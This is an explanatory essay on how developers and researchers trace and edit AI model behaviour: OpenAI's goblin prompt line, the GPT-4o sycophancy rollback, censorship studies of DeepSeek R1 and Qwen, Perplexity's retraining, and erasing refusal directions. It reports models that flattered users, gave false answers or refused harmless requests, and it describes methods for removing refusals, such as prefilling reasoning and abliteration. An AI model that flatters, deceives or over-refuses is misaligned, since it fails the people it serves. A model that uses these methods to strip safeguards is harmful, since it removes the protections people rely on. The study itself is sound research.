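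OpenAI resorted to a written instruction for Codex, telling the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. Mollick guessed its purpose before OpenAI explained it. In a post quoted by Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, he reasoned that such prompts are usually as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line.

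The instruction is a clear case of suppression, and OpenAI told users how to undo it. Its account of the investigation ends with a command for people who want to "let the creatures run free". The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. It does not change the model's weights. OpenAI did not publish how often goblins appeared with and without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

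Only models trained after the repair could show whether OpenAI had removed the habit. The faulty reward and the unfiltered examples had already influenced GPT-5.5, so it can't be used to test the repair. OpenAI published its account in April 2026, too early to include results from any later model.

### When an earlier version exists

In April 2025, OpenAI had dealt with another unwanted habit much faster. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". That comes close to evasion, since a model that praises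 a bad plan is withholding an honest answer.

OpenAI completed the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, though this could only suppress the sycophancy. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took the new weights out of use. The rollback took about 24 hours.

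The company did not need to know the cause to do this. It offered an explanation only afterwards, in what it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

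OpenAI released the new version after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. The users who caused concern after the release presumably gave much the same ratings as the users in the trial, and such ratings are a poor way to detect a model that has learned to please the people giving them.

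Rolling back was practical because the update was only a few days old and OpenAI still had the earlier weights, which it considered acceptable. The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements, such as better use of fresh data. The earlier version may still have been somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI said only that its behaviour was more balanced.

OpenAI had no such version to return to for the goblins. The habit had grown over several generations of models, and OpenAI suspects that it may have begun before GPT-5.1. Going back that far would have meant giving up months of progress to remove a figure of speech. An operator who wanted to avoid unfinished code could have switched to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but that model could process much less text at a time, and more than a quarter of the files in Aider's test were too large for it. It also passed only 26% of the tasks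 with the old editing format, so it is doubtful whether switching would have helped.

### Why OpenAI could trace the goblins

The word "goblin" is easy to count because it is rare in ordinary answers and a program can search millions of responses for it without understanding them. A program can also count some evasion, such as stock refusals or the placeholder comments in Aider's test. But to count answers that are vague or leave out relevant facts, somebody has to know what a complete answer would have contained. Similarly, OpenAI's own evaluations missed the sycophancy because nobody had set them up to test for it.

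The goblins were also concentrated in conversations already labelled as using the Nerdy personality. Nerdy had its own prompt and reward, so comparing the personalities left OpenAI with few possible causes to check. If the same reward had applied to every conversation, "goblin" would have become more common everywhere, and the comparison would have shown nothing unusual. Users complained about unfinished code on many kinds of task, which gave OpenAI no similar clue, and it could say only that some subset of prompts might be affected.

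Finally, OpenAI could look up the answers the model wrote during training, the score each reward gave them, and the examples used for fine-tuning. An operator has none of these records. A company that runs a product on GPT-5.5 could count mentions of goblins in its own conversations, notice a jump after switching models, and add an instruction against them. It could not have discovered that a reward for a personality its customers never used was probably responsible. People who download a model's weights are hardly better off, because the file contains the result of training and not the scores or examples that produced it.

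Even with the records, OpenAI can explain only why goblins became more common, not why one reply about a faulty program mentioned a goblin and the next did not. Records of the data may not always explain even a general tendency. OpenAI said in December 2023 that two training runs on the same data can produce models that refuse differently. If so, the difference must come from something else in the run, such as the random starting numbers or the answers the model happened to sample.

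## DeepSeek and Qwen on forbidden political subjects

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. R1 matched leading American reasoning models on several tests at a much lower cost, so companies elsewhere adopted it. It avoids subjects on which the Chinese government restricts discussion, such as the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square and the status of Taiwan. Unlike OpenAI, which wanted to get rid of the goblins and had the training records to trace them, DeepSeek probably wanted this evasion, and the people who objected to it had only the published weights.

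Chinese law gives DeepSeek a reason to want R1 to avoid forbidden political subjects. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara write in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) that China's rules for AI services require conformity with state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply, or R1 may have picked up part of the habit from censored Chinese text. Outsiders can't tell from R1's answers how it learned to avoid these subjects.

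### Filters and weights

If a downloaded copy of R1 evades a question, the filters on DeepSeek's servers cannot be responsible. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied the published model.

The researchers needed questions that R1 evaded for political reasons. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China was of little use, because many asked for something harmful and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. The researchers instead took subjects from the news organisation China Digital Times's archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, put the rest to R1 and kept those it evaded. This left 10,030 English prompts.

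Because of this selection, the 10,030 prompts cannot show how often R1 evades. To measure that, the researchers had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 evaded every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on another 20. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign of 1958 to 1962.

Only 2.7% of the evasive answers to the 10,030 prompts were refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the evasion. The others were stock statements of the official position. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. R1 skipped its chain of thought before both kinds of answer.

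R1 summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without evading, so it was not simply reacting to forbidden words. When Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts, R1 evaded 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They suspect that DeepSeek's training emphasised these languages differently. That is a guess, but one would expect a habit learned from examples to be uneven in this way.

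Filters on the companies' websites add to the evasion trained into the models' weights. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. The web version of DeepSeek's model likewise blocked many prompts that the downloaded version answered.

Qiu and colleagues tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects, again taken from China Digital Times, and compared its chain of thought with its final answer. For four subjects the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and for eight it returned nothing. The error almost certainly came from a filter, and the empty replies probably did too. For another 72 subjects, or 11%, the chain of thought mentioned the subject but the final answer contained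 none of its keywords. None of this happened with 20 comparison subjects unrelated to China.

The 72 answers are harder to attribute, because the model may have changed the subject or DeepSeek's servers may have replaced its answer. The measure is also crude, since an answer that discussed an event in different words would count as an omission. To see what else was missing, the researchers gave each chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's real answers lacked words such as "objective" and "transparency" more often than V3's did. But V3 is not a neutral reference, because Naseh and colleagues found that it evaded 13% of their prompts.

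The two studies disagree about the chain of thought. In the API test, R1's reasoning mentioned the subject at least once for all 634 subjects that got a reply, whereas Naseh and colleagues found no reasoning before thousands of evasive answers, including those in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used smaller models with stricter moderation. This can't be right, because that study's main results come from the full R1, and the smaller models hardly evaded at all. The wording of the requests may better explain the difference. An invitation to comment on a social issue is vaguer than a direct question, and R1 evidently reacts to the form of a request as well as its subject.

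### A few dozen examples

The smaller models were six existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples to make them reason like R1. They evaded between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. Training on R1's answers evidently did not automatically make them evade political questions as R1 does, perhaps because few of the examples concerned politics.

Naseh and colleagues then tested how many evasive examples are needed to make a model evasive. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 added examples, the model evaded 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it evaded 82%, or 98.5% when all ten contained the same refusal sentence. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the evasion.

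The habit also spread further than the researchers had intended. The model became evasive about other Chinese political subjects, and it more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. These results suggest that the examples responsible for a strong habit could make up a tiny part of the training data, which would make them hard to find even for someone with the records. They do not show how DeepSeek trained R1.

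### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published a version of R1 retrained to remove its political censorship while keeping its reasoning ability. It called the model R1 1776, after the year of American independence. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the method. Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, used them to build a system that detects censorship in several languages, and used that system to collect 40,000 user prompts that had produced censored answers. It then found factual answers, with reasoning, and trained R1 on them. Perplexity called finding good answers one of the biggest challenges, and it has not disclosed where it got them.

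One of Perplexity's example prompts was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to eWeek, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the published weights, describes an evaluation on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity says the model remained fully uncensored and reasoned as well as the original R1. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports that a smaller version, with 70 billion weights, had a "China Censorship" score of 0.2, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. It also reports nearly identical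 results for the two models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

An independent test partly confirms this. Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no refusals or stock answers. They had also got the original R1 to answer 97.9% of the prompts in full, without retraining it, by supplying the first words of its chain of thought. This let them compare the two models' answers to 600 of the questions. One OpenAI model rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%.

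In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. The judging model rated both statements false. Training a model to answer every question fully may also teach it to invent details, though this is speculation. Perplexity's evaluation tested whether the model evaded questions or sanitised its answers, so a confident invention could pass.

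### Refusals in a compressed copy

Perplexity chose the subjects it retrained R1 on and wrote its own test, so it might have missed subjects it hadn't thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding forbidden subjects without starting from a list. The method gets the model to name sensitive subjects by writing the start of its answer, then uses each new subject to find others. To check a subject, it has the model write six requests about it and then tries them on the model. It counts the subject as forbidden if the model fails on at least half of the requests, either by declining to write them or by refusing to carry them out.

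The researchers first tested the method on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published the safety training data. They found about five-sixths of the 36 kinds of request that Tulu 3 had learned to decline. They then applied the method to several 70-billion-parameter models, including DeepSeek's and Perplexity's.

The ordinary copy of Perplexity's model, which stores each weight in 16 bits (in bf16 format), refused none of the ten groups of subjects at issue. An int8 copy, which stores each weight in 8 bits, refused all ten. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and replied that it could not answer.

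The paper's abstract correctly limits the finding to the compressed copy of Perplexity's model. The introduction says the search revealed a substantial body of refusals in Perplexity's model, without mentioning compression at that point. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper for the broader claim that such refusals persist in "decensored" models, but the cited results support this only for the compressed copy.

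Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in the API that Perplexity offered its customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated an uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. If Naseh and colleagues ran their prompts after that date, the fix would explain why they saw no evasion through the same API. Perplexity could not, however, stop others from compressing the weights they had downloaded.

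It is less clear how evasive DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model was before Perplexity changed it. Perplexity gave that model a censorship score of 80.53, and Rager and colleagues found that it refused widely on Chinese political subjects. Yet Naseh and colleagues counted evasion in only 0.15% of its answers to their prompts. Perplexity's score also covers sanitised answers, which could explain some of the gap, but not the refusals that Rager's team saw. Differences in how the teams formatted their prompts may also have contributed. If the first words of the chain of thought can turn evasion into a full answer, a small difference in how the software opened the model's reply might have had a large effect. This matters because, if DeepSeek's model hardly evaded before Perplexity changed it, there was little evasion for compression to restore.

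### Why compression might bring the refusals back

Rager and colleagues did not test why the compressed copy refused, so any explanation is conjecture. The arithmetic of rounding suggests one. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Int8 quantisation halves this by replacing each weight with a whole number between −127 and 127. In the simplest version, a program divides every weight *w* in a group by the same step size *s* and rounds the result:

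stored number = round( *w* / *s* ), where *s* = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 127

When the model runs, it multiplies the stored number by *s* to recover an approximate weight.

If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, the step size *s* is about 0.0039. Suppose retraining raised one weight in the group from 0.099 to 0.100. Both values round to 25 steps, so the compressed copy loses the change. If another weight rose from 0.100 to 0.101, its compressed value would go from 25 steps to 26, which is almost four times the actual change. These errors tend to cancel out over many weights, so rounding probably doesn't erase a correction entirely, but it does add noise.

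Noise from compression could undo the correction if retraining had made an answer only slightly likelier than a refusal. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original model had a 2% probability of reasoning about a Tiananmen question and otherwise refused without reasoning, and retraining raised that probability to 60%. Software that always picks the likelier option would then get an answer every time. If compression lowered the probability to 45%, it would get a refusal every time. On an ordinary question, where the probability might be 99.9%, a shift of similar strength would make no visible difference. That would explain how the model could keep its reasoning ability and still lose the correction.

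Someone could check this by measuring the probabilities before and after compression, and by compressing the model with several rounding methods. If the refusals came from noise near a tipping point, they should vary from one method to another. A simpler possibility is that the two copies ran with different software or prompt formats, and that rounding had little effect.

If these refusals were the model's earlier behaviour returning, Perplexity had suppressed them without removing them, whatever the mechanism. Perplexity's tests gave a correct result for the copy it tested.

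### Cut-off reasoning

R1 skipped its reasoning before its evasive answers, and so did the compressed copy of Perplexity's model in the Tiananmen example. Rager and colleagues tested whether the missing reasoning caused the refusals in DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model.

They first measured the correlation between cut-off reasoning and refusal in a set of 300 responses, balanced between refusals and other answers. Reasoning was cut off before 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60% of the responses with cut-off reasoning were refusals (a precision of 0.60). If the set was split evenly, reasoning was cut off in about 144 of the 150 refusals and 96 of the 150 other answers. Those other answers included brief replies to harmless questions and longer ones that followed the official Chinese line.

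The researchers then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused only three, so skipping the reasoning isn't enough to cause a refusal, even though it predicts one fairly well.

It may still have a weaker effect. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and a word whose score is higher by *d* is exp(*d*) times as likely. Rager's team compared the scores for "Sorry", which often opens a refusal, and "Okay" at the start of the final answer:

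*S* = (score of "Sorry" − score of "Okay", reasoning cut off) / (score of "Sorry" − score of "Okay", full reasoning)

The ratio was 3.43 (±1.21). For example, if "Sorry" were ahead of "Okay" by 0.5 after full reasoning, it would be ahead by about 1.7 after none, and its odds against "Okay" would rise from about 1.6 to 5.6. The researchers conclude that cutting off the reasoning makes refusal more likely, but this holds only if "Sorry" is ahead in both cases. The ratio also leaves out every other word that could begin an answer, so the model could become more likely to say "Sorry" and still say it very rarely.

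A common cause would account for most of the correlation. A political subject may lead the model both to skip its reasoning and to evade the question, in which case making it skip its reasoning on a question about tea would do little to make it evade. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues did the reverse. They made R1 reason about questions it would otherwise evade, and it nearly always answered. The two results are compatible if reasoning can overcome a tendency to evade but skipping it does not create one. However, the experiments used different models, and the words that Naseh and colleagues inserted may have encouraged R1 to answer.

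The effect of reasoning varied between models. Casademunt and colleagues found that switching it on or off did not significantly change the honesty of Qwen3 models.

### False answers from Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but occasionally answer the same questions correctly. This makes them useful for studying elicitation, which means getting a model to reveal information that its usual answers withhold. Earlier elicitation experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something, and such an artificial habit may be easier to undo than one that a developer trained for its own purposes.

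Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and selected 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, favouring those it sometimes got right. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. To establish the correct answers, they extracted facts from 20 replies that GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without the same restrictions, gave to each question. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three replies and that a Google model had verified. The facts for a question about symbols that people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests include candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue.

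The researchers compared instructions to be truthful, changes to the format of the conversation, steering, fine-tuning, and publicly available copies of the models with a direction associated with refusal removed. The most reliable ways to get truthful answers were to have the model continue a plain text instead of replying as an assistant, to put examples of truthful answers before the question, and to fine-tune the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In these examples, an assistant answered honestly even though its system prompt encouraged deception, or admitted that an earlier answer had been deceptive.

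The fine-tuning had a particularly large effect on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two models in the main test, raising the share of facts it revealed from 26% to 73%. The researchers counted a fact as revealed if more of the model's ten answers to a question stated it correctly than contradicted it. The fine-tuning examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have stored them, and Alibaba's training must only have suppressed them.

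The focus on honesty may not fully explain why fine-tuning made the answers more truthful. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary chat examples, also made them more truthful, though by less. The researchers suggest that further training of almost any kind may partly undo the evasion, or that ordinary examples of helpfulness also encourage honesty. The first explanation does not fit all their results, because Qwen3 became less honest when trained on the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model. Putting random chats before a question also helped, even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness, so part of that method's effect may come from the longer conversation.

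The model could often recognise its own false answers. When the researchers presented one of its answers as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, its judgements were nearly as good as those of GPT-4.1-mini. Asking directly for a confession worked with Qwen3-32B, but more of the smaller model's confessions followed truthful answers than false ones.

No technique eliminated false answers. The researchers also tried the two prompting methods on three much larger Chinese models: a later version of R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, and both methods raised the scores considerably.

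The choice of questions affects how the methods compare. The researchers expect that removing the refusal direction would have worked best, and largely ended the censorship, if they had chosen questions that Qwen3 always refused. But much of the evasion in this test consisted of false statements, and removing the refusal direction was not among the most effective methods against those. A developer correcting such a model would therefore have to look for false statements as well as refusals. The developer would also need a reliable source of correct answers, and this study used answers from another company's model.

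### A feature for government positions

The studies so far changed prompts or training and looked at the answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked inside Qwen3-8B for differences from an American model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model's activations are lists of numbers, and the same position in the list can represent different things in different models, so the two sets cannot be compared directly. The researchers therefore used a crosscoder, a small network that learns one set of features to describe both models' activations.

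A standard crosscoder tends to find features that the two models share, because those help it describe both at once. The researchers therefore divided the features in advance into a shared group, a group that could describe only Qwen's activations and a group that could describe only Llama's. They ran both models on the same web text and chats, recorded activations from the middle of each network, and trained the crosscoder to reduce

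error = |*x*<sub>Q</sub> − reconstruction from Qwen and shared features|² + |*x*<sub>L</sub> − reconstruction from Llama and shared features|²

where *x*<sub>Q</sub> and *x*<sub>L</sub> are the activations of Qwen and Llama. (The full formula has a further term that assists training.) The crosscoder used 100 million pairs of activations and received no labels saying which texts were political.

One of Qwen's features was active on material that matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce something close to propaganda, while weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. The researchers repeated the experiment on 30 prompts at several strengths and had a Claude model rate the answers. The stronger the feature, the more closely the answers matched the party's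 positions, and they remained coherent. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect.

The researchers also found separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. The general feature appeared every time they trained the crosscoder, but these narrower ones appeared less consistently. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism among Llama's own features, and strengthening it made Llama assert that the United States was superior to other countries.

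A second comparison, between an OpenAI model and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, showed a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen3 model further, so the feature could have come from Qwen, which weakens the confirmation.

These experiments explain more than a list of evasive answers does, because steering shows that an internal pattern causally affects whether Qwen repeats the official position. Strengthening this pattern on the Tiananmen question replaced a refusal with a statement of the party's view. This suggests that the pattern doesn't simply turn refusal on, and that refusals and stock answers may depend partly on the same mechanism.

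The feature does not explain where the habit came from, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the developer trained it in deliberately or it came from the data. The researchers also partly guided the discovery. The crosscoder had no labels, but they already expected to find features of this kind from the work of Rager and colleagues, and they picked them out of many candidates, most of which did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

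Steering, like a system prompt, changes the model's behaviour only while someone applies it. Thirty prompts are also too few to show what else weakening the feature would change, such as the accuracy of answers about Chinese history that were already correct. A developer also can't use the feature to explain why Qwen refuses one particular question about Tiananmen.

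## Editing refusal inside the network

A developer who can locate a behaviour inside a model, as researchers did with Qwen's political answers, might hope to edit it out of the weights without changing anything else. Refusal is the most thoroughly studied case. A clean edit would let a model answer the pharmacy student's question about snake venom but still refuse to help with a poisoning.

### A direction for refusal

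Researchers find a direction for refusal in the same way as the direction for French, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Suppose a model had only two activations instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is

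(5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

This difference has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new request's position along the direction, here called its reading, is

reading = 0.6 × first activation + 0.8 × second activation

The harmful average has a reading of 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8. If the venom question produced the activations (4, 5), its reading would be 6.4, almost three-quarters of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one, so the model might well refuse.

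In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. One of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers erased the direction, so that every text had a reading of zero along it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. A permanent edit to the weights can have exactly the same effect.

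These experiments show that the direction strongly influences refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their method compared two groups of requests and could not settle this, because the harmful group was also the one that the models refused.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by adding cases where a model made mistakes, either refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. They looked at the activations at the end of the user's request, and again at the end of the formatting text that software inserts between the request and the model's reply.

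When the model reached the end of a harmless request that it went on to refuse wrongly, its internal representation of the request resembled those of other harmless requests. By the end of the formatting text that follows the request, the representation resembled those of harmful requests that the model refused. The pattern was similar in all three models tested, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Qwen.

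The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions carry the same information. They followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions carry different information.

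This is encouraging for fixing over-refusal. If a model's activations already mark the venom question as harmless, the developer only needs to correct what happens afterwards and doesn't have to teach the model anything about venom. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness reading could serve as a check. It correctly classed between 78.5% and 100% of the wrongly refused requests as harmless, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that Meta trained for such decisions, correctly classed between 50% and 84%.

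The check was less reliable on harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered. It identified 94% of them in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Before letting the check overrule refusals, a developer would need to know how often it misclassifies justified refusals as false ones.

The researchers also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and the harmfulness reading hardly changed. Retraining can therefore change how a model uses information about harm without removing that information.

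### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal has only one direction. They used a program to search for directions that controlled refusal, instead of averaging activations. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions. Any mixture of the directions in a set, in positive amounts, also controlled refusal to some extent. They call the region made up of these mixtures a cone. With two directions, it is the wedge between them.

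Changing a network's activations along one direction can affect a perpendicular direction in later layers. In the two-activation example, moving along (0.8, −0.6) leaves the reading on (0.6, 0.8) unchanged at the point of the change, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. But later layers transform the activations non-linearly, which can mix the two directions. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker further on in the network.

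The researchers then searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer. They found several, although each additional one tended to have less effect on refusal. A developer who edits a single direction may therefore leave other routes to refusal intact, and may also weaken a route that was working properly.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of request that a model may decline. Some were harmful, some lacked necessary information, some asked for things the model could not do, and some were harmless but likely to be refused. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and, at nearly the same rate, more harmless ones.

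The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that adding a direction associated with lack of knowledge led models to say they refused because they lacked knowledge, while adding a safety direction led them to mention safety. Joad and colleagues found a group of features active in many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind, which may be why such different directions have such similar effects.

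The directions differed more when the researchers erased them. Erasing the safety direction removed almost all false refusals, but also many justified safety refusals. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. A direction computed from over-refused requests can therefore differ from the general refusal direction and still be a poor tool for correcting over-refusal alone.

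### Repairing over-refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* and found a way to reduce it. They first computed a false-refusal direction from harmless requests that models tend to refuse. When they erased it from Llama 2 7B, the model answered all the harmless requests in one difficult test, but the share of harmful requests it answered also rose from 2.3% to 46.1%.

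The false-refusal direction evidently overlapped with the direction for justified refusals, so the researchers subtracted the overlap. For example, if the direction for justified refusals is (0.6, 0.8) and the false-refusal direction is (1, 0.5), the overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Subtracting 1 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 0.5) leaves (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals. When the researchers erased only what remained of the false-refusal direction, the share of difficult harmless requests that Llama 2 7B answered rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. The model answered only 3.1% of the harmful requests.

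They repeated the repair on four other models, and the table shows the percentage of requests each model answered before and after. The first two columns of results cover harmless requests from OR-Bench and a difficult selection from XSTest, and the last covers 100 harmful requests.

| Model | OR-Bench, harmless | XSTest, harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 5 → 5 |
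| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 4 → 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 3 → 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 5 → 5 |

The XSTest results are the better evidence that the repair generalises, because Wang and colleagues computed the false-refusal direction from other OR-Bench requests. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by about a point at most. Three of the models each answered two more harmful requests out of 100. This small rise could be chance in any one model, but a developer would want a larger test before releasing the edited version.

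Even after the repair, Llama 2 70B still refused about 70% of the difficult OR-Bench requests. The researchers also identified refusals of harmless requests by stock openings such as "I'm sorry", so they would have counted a vague or deflecting reply, like most of R1's on political questions, as an answer.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that no single direction can fix over-refusal, because over-refusal takes a different form in each task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. In the middle of the network, the activations grouped mainly by task, and wrongly refused translation requests lay close to those the model carried out. The direction from answered to refused requests differed between tasks.

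Maskey and colleagues compared erasing the general refusal direction with steering designed for each task. Erasing the general direction reduced false refusals from 55% to 25%, but reduced justified ones even more, from 65% to 20%. The task-specific method eliminated false refusals and left justified refusals at 30%. It is more precise, as they emphasise, but it still removed more than half of the justified refusals. The comparison rests on small samples and single runs, and the main set of prompts included only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

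These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. The general edit that performed badly here erased the ordinary refusal direction without first separating false refusals from justified ones. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly direct questions, whereas a translation request includes the alarming words as part of another task. A single edit may work reasonably well for direct questions and poorly for requests like translation. Steering by task might cover both, but the developer would have to know which task a user had in mind and prepare for it in advance.

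### Side effects of an edit

An edit that changes refusal as intended may also change unrelated behaviour. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction from language models, the models scored about as well as before on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. But they consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The largest Yi model, for example, fell from 55.4 to 51.9. The researchers point out that the test covers stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

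The size of this loss depends partly on which direction the editor picks. Wollschläger and colleagues made their search avoid directions that changed answers to harmless requests, and this cut the loss on TruthfulQA by 40% on average. Erasing the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while erasing the direction from the search lowered it to 56.7.

Standard tests mostly measure ability, so they can miss a change in how cautious or optimistic a model is. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft from July 2026, Fafuła looked for such changes by comparing the official versions of Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 with copies that someone else had already edited. "Abliteration" is a common name for deleting a refusal direction from a model's weights.

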